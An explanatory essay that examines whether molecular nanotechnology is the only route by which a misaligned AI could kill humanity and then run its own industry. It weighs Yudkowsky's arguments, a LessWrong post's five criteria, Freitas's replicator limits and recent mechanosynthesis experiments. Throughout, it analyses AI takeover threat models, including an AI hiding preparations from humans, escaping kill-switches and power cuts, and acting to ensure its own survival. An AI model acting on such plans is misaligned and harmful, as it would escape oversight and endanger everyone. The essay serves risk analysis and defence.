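# Is molecular nanotechnology the only way an AI could both kill humanity and replace human industry?

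## What is the claim, and which two abilities does it join?

Since at least the 2000s, people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued about whether a very capable system with goals that conflict with human ones could kill everyone. To carry on with its goals afterwards, the AI would also have to survive without people. A weapon might be enough to kill everyone, but surviving would take an industry, because AI systems run on chips in data centres, and people make the chips, generate the power and replace whatever breaks. In Cotra and Lee's published conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the research organisation METR guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

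Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology that would use molecular machines to build products by placing atoms or molecules in designed positions. The argument is that if such machines could copy themselves, they could reach and kill nearly everybody within a short time and then manufacture whatever the AI needed. The stronger uniqueness claim is that only molecular nanotechnology offers both abilities. If that is right, every substitute pathway, meaning any route to AI takeover or human extinction without this technology, leaves the AI without at least one of them.

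### The two abilities

A near-total kill is the death, within days or weeks, of so many people that the survivors cannot organise resistance. It falls short of extinction, so a catastrophe that spared a few thousand herders and islanders with no army, no factory and no way to reach one another would qualify. The definition excludes a war that killed four billion people but left several governments working, because those governments could still bomb a data centre.

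Replacement capacity is the ability to supply power, chips, materials, machines and repairs without human labour. For example, if a transformer burns out at an electrical substation, the AI's machines can install a spare. When the spares run out, they can mine copper and wind a new transformer. How much replacement capacity an AI needs depends on its goal. Keeping one building running for ten years takes far less than expanding across a continent.

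*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) sets a demanding standard. It defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In a conversation with Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology for *Understanding AI*, Cotra gives the example of a plague that one day kills every human. Self-sufficient AI systems would go on repairing what broke and maintaining the power plants. They would also mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. The definition covers physical infrastructure as well as software, so a program with no factories does not qualify, however capable it is. It also requires growth, so upkeep alone is not enough.

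Cotra regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone and proposes weaker ones that come before it. She most wants somebody to measure how many people an AI population still needs. Once that number falls from a million to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could matter a great deal in a takeover. Replacement capacity therefore comes in degrees, and an argument that treats it as all or nothing will overstate the difficulty the AI faces at some stage before full self-sufficiency.

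Molecular nanotechnology can be pictured as a box on a table that takes in simple carbon compounds and produces a solar cell, a computer or another box. The box would contain molecular assemblers, machines that could follow instructions to build many different structures, possibly including copies of themselves. Nobody has built an assembler. The word "nanotechnology" also covers much existing science, such as work on very fine particles and very thin films, but none of that has either of the two abilities.

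### From fast minds to fast hands

The reasoning behind the claim goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk," in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports, was answering an objection that many people find natural. The objection is that however fast an AI thinks, it can act only as fast as the people who carry out its orders, so its speed is no great threat.

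He begins his reply by noting that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres per second, or one two-millionth of the speed of light, and that a brain could compute a million times faster than ours without breaking any law of physics. Such a mind would live through a subjective year every 31 seconds. He then asks the reader to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. The people inside would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms. He argues that a fast AI would be in the same position and would look for "rapid infrastructure", his term for a means of acting on the outside world quickly and on a large scale.

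Molecular nanotechnology fits that description for two reasons. First, its basic operations are fast. Yudkowsky cites a 1992 analysis by the engineer Eric Drexler, which described molecular manipulators that complete more than a million operations per second. Second, atoms are a ready supply of precise, identical parts, so the machines could copy themselves and the infrastructure could grow exponentially. In Yudkowsky's sketch, crude molecular machines build better ones, and the AI has its infrastructure about a week after it learns to design the first proteins. He describes the whole scenario as only something he was thinking of, and says he does not know the shortest path.

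The chapter allows for alternatives to nanotechnology. It names nanotechnology as the obvious candidate but adds at once "though there may be other ways", and later refers to nanotechnology "or some other form of rapid infrastructure". It does, however, give the most basic reason for thinking nanotechnology special, which is that killing is barely a separate task. The AI rearranges matter to suit its goals, and people die because it has another use for the atoms in their bodies. In this picture the two abilities are one, because manufacturing on a large enough scale is what kills people. A virus or a bomb, by contrast, can destroy people but has no further use once they are dead.

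Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2022 with *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, would be lethal. The second item is the general claim that a sufficiently powerful mind with a moderately wide channel for affecting the world would find it easy to reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". His usual example is nanotechnology, which he chose because what it could physically achieve had already been analyzed in detail. In this example, tiny machines copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread around the planet, and kill everyone at the same moment.

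He calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much, and might well find something better that no human has thought of. One feasible route is enough to support that claim, but showing that nanotechnology is the only route would require ruling out all the others, which is much harder and which he does not try to do. The next item in *AGI Ruin* lists several kinds of dangerous system, and some of them, such as one that is good enough at manipulating people, need no nanotechnology.

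If molecular assemblers turned out to be impossible, the lower-bound argument would lose its best example, and a fair-minded reader would trust it somewhat less. But the uniqueness claim would still stand, and it would then lead to the comforting conclusion that no AI could ever both kill humanity and replace its industry.

### Five criteria

The claim that nanotechnology is required appears explicitly in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. Its summary opens by granting that nanotechnology "seems the only option for AI to kill everybody". The post then tries to explain why this would be so on Yudkowsky's view, listing five criteria that an AI's infrastructure would have to meet and what would go wrong for the AI if it didn't meet them.

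| Criterion | What nanotechnology would give the AI | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Nobody detects the preparations before the final strike | Humans see a conventional robot industry going up and attack it before it is complete |
| Rapid elimination | Everyone dies at once | People have time to retaliate |
| Independence from humans | The infrastructure runs with no human involvement | The AI needs constant electricity and people do not, so they can hurt it by destroying the grid; it also stays tied to a few data centres, which air strikes, sabotage, kill-switch codes or power cuts could stop |
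| Swift construction | A few weeks of preparation, then a few days for the first machines to replicate | The post offers no separate reason, beyond the strategic lead that speed gives to the first AGI |
| A route to greater computing power | Better computers than today's chips, and with them a rapid climb in intelligence | Other AIs soon reach a similar level |

Only two of the five criteria match the abilities in the uniqueness claim. Rapid elimination is an extreme form of the near-total kill, and independence from humans is replacement capacity. Of the other three, one is about avoiding human detection and two are about getting ahead of rival AIs. The list is therefore stricter than the claim, because a technology could provide both abilities and still fail the list by being slow to build or easy to see. It is an open question whether such a failure would save anyone. For example, a robot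 industry that people built willingly and in plain view would completely fail the concealment test, but this would not hinder the AI if nobody wanted to attack the industry.

The reasons also differ in strength. The point about electricity is solid, since humans lived without it for nearly all of their history and no data centre runs for long without it. The point about computing power is the weakest, because an AI might have no close rivals or might hold them back by other means. The post also concedes that the first AI must already be mildly superintelligent to design the first nanobots, so nanotechnology can extend the AI's lead in intelligence but cannot create it.

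*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* allows two exceptions. One is a takeover in a fully robotised world, where every household already owns a robot. The other is biotechnology in which the AI programs living organisms to carry out tasks. The post plays down the biological exception, arguing that it is really a variety of nanotechnology and that an AI could not move its own computations into living tissue. The first argument is a matter of definition, and it makes the uniqueness claim too easy to defend by counting one of the strongest alternatives to nanotechnology as nanotechnology. Drexler's machines would put atoms in chosen positions, whereas a reprogrammed microbe grows in the ordinary way from proteins and nucleic acids, and biologists already know how to alter one. The second argument is a substantive objection, but it applies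 only to an AI that has no other source of computers.

The post gives the clearest statement of the uniqueness claim and makes the case for it, but its aim is to refute it. According to the post, many readers think superintelligence and nanotechnology are each unlikely, and the two together even less likely, which explains much of the scepticism about AI risk. It therefore describes a scenario that needs neither, in which an AI gains control of a country, has robots build a robot industry there, and only then attacks the rest of the world. It concludes that nanotechnology is the best candidate for infrastructure that runs without humans, but is not necessary.

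That text also limits the claim to an AI that kills all humans and takes over the planet. Only such an AI needs independent infrastructure. An AI could kill everybody and perish with them without using robots, and it could rule by enslaving people without robots or a massacre.

### The argument in premises

None of these texts lays out the full argument. It needs six premises, and each can be tested by answering a different factual question.

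1. An AI that is to outlast humanity needs replacement capacity. How much it needs, and how soon, depends on what would stop working after humans died and on how far an AI could get by salvage, that is, by running and rebuilding from the chips, solar panels, vehicles and parts that a dead civilisation leaves behind.
2. It needs replacement capacity and a near-total kill at the same moment. This fails if there is some order of events, such as a long peaceful build-up or a gradual loss of human power, in which a gap between the two does the AI no harm.
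3. Molecular nanotechnology could do both jobs. The test is whether there is a believable mechanism by which one molecular technology kills and also manufactures.
4. A nanotechnology good enough to kill would also be good enough to run an economy. Something that can only copy itself and harm people is a weapon, and an economy needs thousands of different products.
5. Every other weapon leaves the AI without replacement capacity. Here the candidates are pathogens, nuclear weapons and drones, and the test is what each could destroy and what it would leave undone.
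6. Nothing else could supply replacement capacity in time to go with such a weapon. The chief rivals are robots that take over human industry before an attack, and engineered biology.

If all six premises hold, an AI can both kill humanity and replace human industry only through molecular nanotechnology. Premises 3 and 4, which are about nanotechnology itself, could both be false while 5 and 6 were true. In that case, no technology would let the AI do both, and it would have to keep people alive.

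Premise 6 is needed because "only nanotechnology offers both abilities" is ambiguous. It can mean that no other single technology has both, which may well be true but would settle very little, because an AI could use more than one technology. For example, it might have a pathogen that can kill eight billion people and robots that can repair power lines. The claim is worth arguing about only if it also rules out such combinations, which premise 5 alone does not do.

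### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that an AI would need nanotechnology may have any of three things in mind, and each takes different evidence to overturn.

The strongest version of the claim is that no combination of means without nanotechnology could give an AI both abilities, however long it took. A single workable alternative would refute this, even one that took fifty years and a great deal of human help. This version appears in the opening summary of the LessWrong post but is dropped later in the post.

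On a middle version of the claim, nanotechnology is the only way for an AI to gain both abilities at once. Other routes may exist, but on each of them the AI would gain one ability before the other and have to survive the interval. An AI that built up a robot industry over decades would risk discovery, a change of policy or a rival system throughout that time. An AI that killed humanity first would have to keep its machines running with whatever was left. The possibility of a slow robot economy therefore does not refute this version. A critic would have to either find another technology that provides both abilities together or show that the interval is safe enough for an AI to accept.

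The weakest version of the claim is that nanotechnology is merely the fastest route. Yudkowsky's chapter supports about this much, since rapid infrastructure is all about speed. The LessWrong post gives rough figures of some weeks for nanotechnology and around a year for robots, which fit this version. It shows no calculation for either figure, and both assume a very capable AI. Cotra's position is also close to this version. In her exchange with Lee, she describes two very different routes to self-sufficient AI, one through humanoid robots and one through superintelligence that invents nanobots, and she thinks it plausible that small, self-replicating, partly biological machines arrive before the robots are ready. She thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient by one route or another within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, though he too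 allows that a clever enough AI would probably work something out, perhaps after decades of developing a different kind of technology.

Both sceptics and people worried about AI use the argument. *One does not simply replace the humans*, a sceptical reply to the second item of *AGI Ruin*, argues that an AI could not start a nuclear war, because the war would wreck its own computers, and could not release a deadly virus, because with everyone dead it would have no way to act in the physical world. The post also describes the nanotechnology story as hard to believe, arguing that even a secret nanofactory would probably be discovered before it could mass-produce a replacement for human industry. It concludes that an AI that wants to survive would do better to cooperate with people, who will maintain its hardware in return for money or for a cause. It makes an exception for an AI that does not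 care whether it survives. It also accepts that a patient AI might persuade humans to build its robots, but argues that this would give other AIs time to appear and perhaps to defend us. The post therefore mainly argues against sudden extinction, and its case against slow extinction depends on what those other AIs would choose to do.

Others use the same reasoning to explain why nanotechnology matters so much in the literature on AI risk. If only nanotechnology would let an AI strike without warning and without needing people afterwards, then defenders know which technology to watch. The LessWrong post draws this conclusion from its five criteria, and suggests that closing DNA synthesis laboratories in an emergency, or developing ways to detect nanotechnology, might weaken such an attack.

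These two camps need different versions of the claim. Someone explaining why nanotechnology deserves attention needs only to claim that it would be the fastest route. A sceptic who argues that nanotechnology is fanciful, and that AI therefore will not exterminate us, needs it to be the only route.

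## How could one molecular technology both kill and manufacture?

People have expected one molecular technology to serve very different ends since at least 1981. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) argued that people who learned to design proteins could go on to build molecular machinery that positions reactive groups of atoms precisely. He thought this could lead to great advances in both computers and the manipulation of biological materials. An AI needs computers and people are made of biological material, so the paper already contained a rough outline of both abilities in the uniqueness claim.

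Proponents argue that such machinery could both kill and manufacture because the assembler could copy itself. The copies would consist largely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which are abundant in air, water and living things, and they could run on sunlight, so their number would grow without human labor. Once there were enough of them, new instructions would switch them from copying themselves to making something else.

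Molecular machines could make almost anything. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* described future products including computer switches and wires the size of molecules, materials more than 50 times stronger than steel of the same weight, and surgical instruments fine enough to operate on cells. A device that can repair a cell can presumably destroy one too, so the machines could supply both the weapon and, afterwards, the AI's solar cells and computers. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* quotes Drexler's warning that assemblers will "not be able to build everything that could exist", but an AI would need only the products that keep it running.

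### A factory on a desktop

Drexler designed two quite different kinds of machine for molecular manufacturing. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of machines that copy themselves, describes both. One is a self-contained replicator that builds copies of itself if it has enough fuel and raw materials, which it takes in through pores at one end. A tape that holds its instructions fills most of the inside, and computer-controlled arms do the building.

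The other is the desktop factory in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, the 1992 book that gives the classic technical case for molecular nanotechnology. Its machines stay in fixed positions, and none can copy itself. A solution of small organic molecules flows in, and a sorting mechanism picks out the useful ones and orients them. Rows of simple machines, which Drexler calls mills, join the molecules into blocks up to about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. Programmable arms assemble these blocks into larger ones, and larger arms then join those. After ten stages, each with bigger and slower machines than the one before, the factory delivers an object weighing about a kilogram and measuring about 20 centimetres.

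A single arm would be far too slow. According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a paper on a similar system, a machine that placed a million atoms per second would take more than a billion years to build one gram. But thousands of Drexler's arms would fit in a cubic micron, so a factory could run enormous numbers of them at once.

Freitas and Merkle report Drexler's estimate that a factory weighing about a kilogram would make a kilogram of product in about an hour. If it could make every part of itself, it could also build a second factory in about an hour. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) gives the same figure from Drexler's chapter on manufacturing systems, along with 1.1 kilowatts of waste heat. Drexler is more cautious in the list of claims at the front of *Nanosystems*, where he says only that a production system could double itself in under 10,000 seconds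 (2.8 hours).

These are all calculations. Rintamaki thinks the book's mathematics is good enough to be interesting but is undecided on this claim, because nobody is close to assembling things in stages like this and because friction among so many tiny parts could be worse than Drexler allowed for. There are still few relevant experiments, and they concern much earlier steps.

A factory of this kind could kill only through what it makes, because its machines cannot move about. It also needs a supply of raw materials. Freitas (2006) imagines household nanofactories that run on acetylene or propane, piped in like natural gas, and today people run the plants and pipelines that supply such gases. A replicator that operated in the open could spread by itself, but the tape in Drexler's design describes only one product, another replicator. Drexler (2004) argues in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that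 systems that do not replicate themselves are the simpler and more efficient way to manufacture. So the "one technology" in the uniqueness claim is a shared method of building things, and the machine that kills people could be different from the one that makes the AI's computers.

### The argument from algae

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a supplement to their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that nature already contains something very like these machines, namely algae. Algae run on sunlight, copy themselves and can be as small as a micron across. Many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two. They also contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and build the proteins they specify. Since algae exist, microscopic solar-powered factories that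 copy themselves and take instructions must be possible.

They also argue that an engineer could do much better than evolution. Evolution works through small changes that each bring some advantage, and it has built mostly with proteins, whose folded shapes hold together through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. An engineer has neither restriction. The engineer could start with ribosomes, which make proteins. Proteins already help make other materials, such as bone and wood, and designed proteins might make the first tools for handling stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence with Drexler's kind of technology could produce tiny factories that double in number every hour, run on air and sunlight, and join together into large structures such as power plants.

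Algae show that small size, solar power, self-copying and programmability can go together in a protein-based object that lives in water, but not that a machine can place atoms one by one to make hard materials. Rintamaki, who sympathises with Drexler's project, thinks biology is a poor proof of that because its materials and surroundings are so different. Freitas and Merkle, answering critics who call assemblers impossible, point out that the ribosome already builds exact molecular structures to order, so no general law can forbid it. That seems right, but it rules out only the most sweeping objections. If anything, algae are better evidence for designed organisms, an alternative to molecular nanotechnology, than for machines made of diamond.

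Drexler's estimate of hourly doubling is also for a different machine, a factory fed on organic molecules, which already contain a good deal of energy. A machine that gets its carbon from air has to extract it from carbon dioxide, which takes a lot of energy.

### Eighty doublings and a supply of sunlight

If air-fed machines could nevertheless double every hour, one replicator could become a million tonnes of them in 80 hours, or a little over three days. This assumes that the first replicator has a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, about that of a cube of water one micron on a side. A million tonnes is 10⁹ kilograms, so the stock has to grow by a factor of 10²⁴, which takes 80 doublings, since 2⁸⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The starting size hardly matters, because even the smallest assembler in Drexler's book, which Freitas and Merkle put at about 20 million atoms, would weigh about 2,500 times less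 and add only about eleven hours.

The machines would also need energy for this. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, puts the energy needed to form diamond from carbon dioxide at about 33 megajoules per kilogram. Better design cannot reduce this, because the energy is stored in the carbon and released if the carbon burns. A million tonnes therefore needs at least 3.3 × 10¹⁶ joules. Suppose the machines cover 1,000 square kilometres, where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and capture 10 per cent of it. They would then have 20 gigawatts and need at least 19 days.

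The table combines the two calculations. Each row is ten doublings after the one above it, which multiplies the mass by about a thousand.

| Time at one doubling an hour | Mass of machines | Power needed to double again in an hour | Sunlit land needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 1 kilogram | 9 kilowatts | 460 square metres |
| 60 hours | 1 tonne | 9 megawatts | 0.46 square kilometres |
| 70 hours | 1,000 tonnes | 9 gigawatts | 460 square kilometres |
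| 80 hours | 1 million tonnes | 9 terawatts | 460,000 square kilometres |

For nearly three days, only copying speed limits growth. After about 71 hours the machines weigh roughly 2,200 tonnes, and doubling again within the hour would take all the solar power that 1,000 square kilometres can provide. From then on, sunlight limits growth to about 2,200 tonnes an hour, however many machines there are, so a faster assembler would make no difference. Reaching a million tonnes takes 19 more days, for a total of about 22.

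Other assumptions change the timetable. If each doubling took ten hours, copying speed would limit growth for the first month. If building each kilogram took 100 megajoules, which Freitas reports as Drexler's estimate for machines not designed to save energy, the stage limited by sunlight would last 58 days.

The machines might also spread over more land as they multiplied. Growth would then stay exponential, but its rate would depend on how thin the layer of machinery was. A million tonnes spread over 1,000 square kilometres is one kilogram per square metre. At that density, the machines would need 19 days to collect enough sunlight to build their own weight in new machinery, however much land they covered. To double in an hour, they would have to weigh about two grams per square metre, which is a film about a micron thick. Pond scum can be that thin, but a landscape of factories, power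 lines and computers cannot, so the machines that do the manufacturing would multiply much more slowly than the simplest replicators.

### Freitas's limits on runaway replicators

Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex when he wrote the paper, asked the more extreme question of how quickly replicators could consume the entire living world. He calls this global ecophagy, and most people call it grey goo. He assumes the replicators are mostly carbon and get both their carbon and their energy from living things. He estimates that all living matter on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, 23 per cent of it carbon. His smallest replicator has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. (He credits Drexler with a figure of about 1,000 seconds for a general manufacturing system, which is faster than the hour in Drexler's worked design.) With nothing else to slow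 them, the descendants of one replicator would use up all of this carbon in about two hours.

Freitas then looks at what would slow the replicators. Those that drift on the wind need about a month to cover the world from a single starting point, although many starting points would remove most of that delay. They may also run short of materials. Existing designs use so much sulphur, compared with what living things and rocks contain, that copying might take up to 41 times as long. Algae in the open ocean are similarly short of iron. The replicators also could not work very slowly, because plants grow back. Freitas estimates that they would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter each year to outpace regrowth.

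Heat is a tighter limit. Living matter holds about ten times as much energy per square metre of land as a day's sunlight brings, but machines that use it quickly also give off heat quickly. Freitas calculates that, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, replicators that kept global warming to about 4°C would need about 20 months. If they let the Earth's average surface temperature rise from 8°C in his simple model to 27°C, the heat-limited stage would last about seven months. At 100°C the last doubling could take as little as 12 days, but water boils at that temperature, and the replicators might lose the chemistry that lets them feed.

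Replicators of this kind therefore cannot be both quick and inconspicuous. Freitas puts the threshold for immediate detection by climate measurements near 4°C of warming, so anything that finished in under 20 months would be detected sooner. The 20 months may be an underestimate, because it matches the time in his table for the last doubling alone, and elsewhere he says that the whole heat-limited stage lasts about twice as long.

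These limits would do little to hinder an AI with more modest aims. In the seven-month case, heat begins to slow the replicators only when they weigh about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of all living matter. An AI that wanted a million tonnes of machinery would stay well below that. If its machines ran on sunlight, they would also add little heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that light anyway. People might still notice 1,000 square kilometres of unfamiliar machinery in satellite photographs, though not in the temperature record.

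Freitas also considers replicators that float in the air, feed on its gases and run on sunlight. He thinks they would be very difficult to design, because they would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. In existing designs, one component is 91 per cent those elements, but two others are more than half silicon, which air contains only as traces of dust. If somebody did build such replicators, their number could double in about 46 minutes. The descendants of a single one would darken the sky completely in two days, ignoring the time they would need to spread around the world. After that they would shade one another and exponential growth would stop, so using up the rest of the carbon in the air would take another 72 days. Instruments could detect a 1 per cent loss of sunlight, but only about three and a half hours before the sky went dark. Even then, people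 with stored food and fuel would not die from the darkness within two days.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite this paper for the claim that solar-powered machines living on air could black out the sky in less than three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere". This combines two of Freitas's scenarios. The machines that darken the sky in two days feed on air, and it is a different kind that consumes the biosphere, over months.

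They also have a reasonable criticism of his numbers. Most of each floating machine is a shield against ultraviolet light, which Freitas included because he assumed that a single broken bond would disable the machine. They think this assumption is false. Without the shield, the machine would have about a fifth of the radius, and on Freitas's formulas its descendants could darken the sky in about eleven hours. The 72 days would still stay the same, because smaller machines copy themselves faster but block out the sun at a lower total weight, and the two effects cancel out.

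The two authors guess that the shortest physically possible time to consume the biosphere might be anywhere from three hours to thirty days. Anything close to three hours would need machines that waste about a thousandth as much energy as Freitas assumes, and he knew of no such design.

Freitas concludes that careful monitoring would reveal every scenario he examined early enough for defences to work. But those defences are also nanotechnology, as sophisticated as the attacking machines, and Freitas and Merkle repeat that they would take significant effort to develop and deploy. A critic in an online discussion of the paper objected that grey goo could wipe out the world ten times over before anyone had built such a system. Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, replied that existing sensors could pick out very small hot spots. This reply addresses how to detect the machines but not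 how to stop them. If an AI had nanotechnology and people did not, a warning would save them only if they could destroy the machines by ordinary means.

### What is left of "fast" and "immediate"

These timetables all start from a working replicator, so they exclude the time an AI would need to design, test and build one. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would not need very long, but this is only their best guess.

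Once a replicator exists, the killing could be fast. The LessWrong post allows a few days for the first machines to multiply, which agrees well with the 80 hours above. A deliberate attack would need far less material than converting the biosphere, so sunlight and heat would hardly delay it. The slowest step might be reaching everyone, which takes about a month if the machines start from one place and drift on the wind. In Yudkowsky's usual example, the deaths all come at the same moment, so it is fair to call them "immediate". But by then the machines would have been multiplying and spreading for days or weeks, and somebody might have found them.

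Manufacturing would take longer, depending on how much the AI builds. Making a million tonnes would take about three weeks on generous assumptions, or about two months if each kilogram requires 100 megajoules. Replacing human industry could require much more than a million tonnes. Freitas uses a figure for the world's power generation that works out at roughly 10 terawatts. Supplying that much at 20 watts per square metre would take 500,000 square kilometres of collectors, which would weigh 500 million tonnes at one kilogram per square metre. Growing from one million tonnes to 500 million would take nine more doublings at 19 days each, or nearly six months. That is still very fast compared with any industry people have built, and an AI might need only a small fraction of that capacity.

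Even so, an AI would not gain the two abilities at the same time. If it attacked as soon as it had enough replicators to kill everyone, it would have almost no industry of its own and would depend for some weeks or months on whatever power stations and computers were still working. To avoid that, it would have to build its industry first, while people were still alive to see it.

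## Would a nanotechnology that can kill also be able to run an economy?

Killing and manufacturing place very different demands on a machine, so one that is excellent at killing could be useless for making anything. This is a problem for premise 4, according to which a nanotechnology good enough to kill nearly everyone, using microscopic machines that multiply outdoors on air and sunlight, could also run an economy.

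### A replicator and a factory

A replicator that kills has to find its own materials and energy, copy itself, spread and do harm. It needs only one set of instructions, which never has to change. It can also be unreliable. If each machine makes one copy per generation and a tenth of the copies never work, the population still grows by a factor of 1.9 each generation instead of 2. The copies don't have to cooperate, because each can do its damage alone.

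A factory has to accept new instructions, make many kinds of parts to specification, and join them into objects far larger than its own machines. An AI might need a pump this week and memory chips next week. A single misshapen part can jam the pump. But a factory can stay in one place and use purified materials delivered to it.

Drexler himself shifted his focus from self-replicating machines to factories. Foresight Institute's *drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* explains that his 1981 article took living things as its model, which is why early discussions paid so much attention to self-replication, and that he later arrived at a very different, non-biological approach. The piece announced *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), in which Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argue that an efficient molecular factory would not need to move about,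 feed on natural materials, evolve or contain any machine that copies itself. They think someone could build a free-living replicator, but only with great difficulty and for little benefit, since other weapons would be easier to make. If they are right, the best machine for manufacturing would be different from the best weapon.

The way a factory receives its instructions could widen the difference between a factory and a weapon. Freitas and Merkle recommend a "broadcast architecture", in which the molecular machines wait for signals from an external computer instead of carrying complete plans. They say this virtually eliminates the chance of the machines replicating outside a highly artificial setting. That makes the factory safer, but it would also make the machines a poor weapon unless the AI could signal them wherever they went.

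Premise 4 therefore has the inference backwards. A factory that could make almost anything could make weapons, so an AI that could run an economy with nanotechnology could very probably kill with it too. But a replicator that can only copy itself and do harm can't make pumps or chips for the AI. Once people were gone, the AI would also need more than Phoenix and Drexler's factory, because nobody would deliver the purified materials. It would need nanotechnology that could make as wide a range of products as the factory and, like a wild replicator, run on whatever materials are around it.

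### What laboratories have built so far

Nobody has built either kind of machine. Rintamaki divides the path to molecular manufacturing into five steps. The first is mechanosynthesis, or pushing molecules together to cause a chemical reaction at a chosen spot. The next four are a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see.

Researchers have been moving single atoms for decades. Rintamaki recounts that an IBM team spelled out the company's name in 1990 with 35 xenon atoms at 4 kelvin (−269°C), and that a Japanese group used mechanical force in 2003 to pick up silicon atoms and put them back. Few relevant experiments followed. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was a prominent sceptic. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, which discusses a debate taped in 2005, quotes his objection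 that nobody had managed "the most basic step", removing a hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. Moriarty later won British funding to try such experiments. His group switched from diamond to silicon after ten months because diamond's surface is extremely hard to image atom by atom.

The most advanced work now comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing. In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, a sharp metal tip moves over a surface and senses its shape from a tiny electric current. The exact arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip is unknown and can change during an experiment. CBN reverses this set-up by scattering tall, specially designed molecules over a silicon wafer and moving a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule serves as both the microscope's tip and a chemical tool that can add atoms to the chip or remove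 them.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to place carbon. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the hydrogen-covered surface of a silicon chip to create a reactive site. Next they stripped a protective iodine atom from a tool to expose a pair of carbon atoms, and lined the tool up with the site. With the voltage off, they brought the chip and tool together repeatedly, going 50 picometres deeper each time (less than half the length of the carbon pair) and taking an image after each approach. Eventually the carbon bonded to the silicon and stayed there when they pulled the tool away. Their largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four atoms.

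In the company's other 2026 paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence to make an L-shaped gap, at 77 kelvin (−196°C). The table's entry for the company's earlier hydrogen experiment is based on *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in Biostasis, a newsletter sympathetic to cryonics.

| Operation on silicon | Successes | Reported by |
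|---|---|---|
| Remove one chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Biostasis |
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom at 4 kelvin | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
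| Remove a silicon atom at 77 kelvin | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

These results bear on an old dispute about whether assemblers are possible. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that a tool's "fingers" would be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go of an atom. Biostasis argues that CBN's experiments show that both are design problems, at least in these limited systems. That seems fair, since the tools do let go of their carbon most of the time. But Moriarty's challenge was about diamond, and all of this work is on silicon.

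The results also come from a single source. Everyone who wrote the silicon paper works or has worked for CBN, and the company treats the underlying data as its property. Freitas and Merkle, two of the longest-standing advocates of this technology, co-wrote both 2026 papers. Biostasis lists independent replication as still to come.

CBN has taken the first step on Rintamaki's scale and is perhaps starting on the second. Neither of its 2026 papers reports how long one placement takes. But a procedure that uses a fresh tool for each carbon pair, and pauses for an image after each approach, cannot come close to the million operations per second that Drexler calculated for one molecular device.

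Other researchers are trying to build with DNA and proteins that assemble themselves in water. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked into the field, it found experts divided about which route was more promising. Drexler favoured self-assembly, whereas Moriarty was more enthusiastic about scanning probes. Self-assembly has already produced the faster and larger machines. In 2018 a group in Munich reported a 25-nanometre arm, mounted on a DNA plate 55 nanometres across, that electric fields could swing between positions in milliseconds. In 2025 researchers at the University of Washington reported enzymes, designed from scratch on a computer, that split a common type of chemical bond. Billions of such objects can form at once in a drop of liquid. But the DNA arm does not build anything, and each enzyme carries out only the kind of reaction its designers chose, so neither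 is close to a machine that could make a pump from a plan.

### Somewhere for the AI to run

Immediately after an attack, the AI would still be running on its existing chips. It could keep them working, which takes steady electricity, cooling and spare parts, or move to new computers built by its nanotechnology. A machine that can only copy itself and kill couldn't do either of these things.

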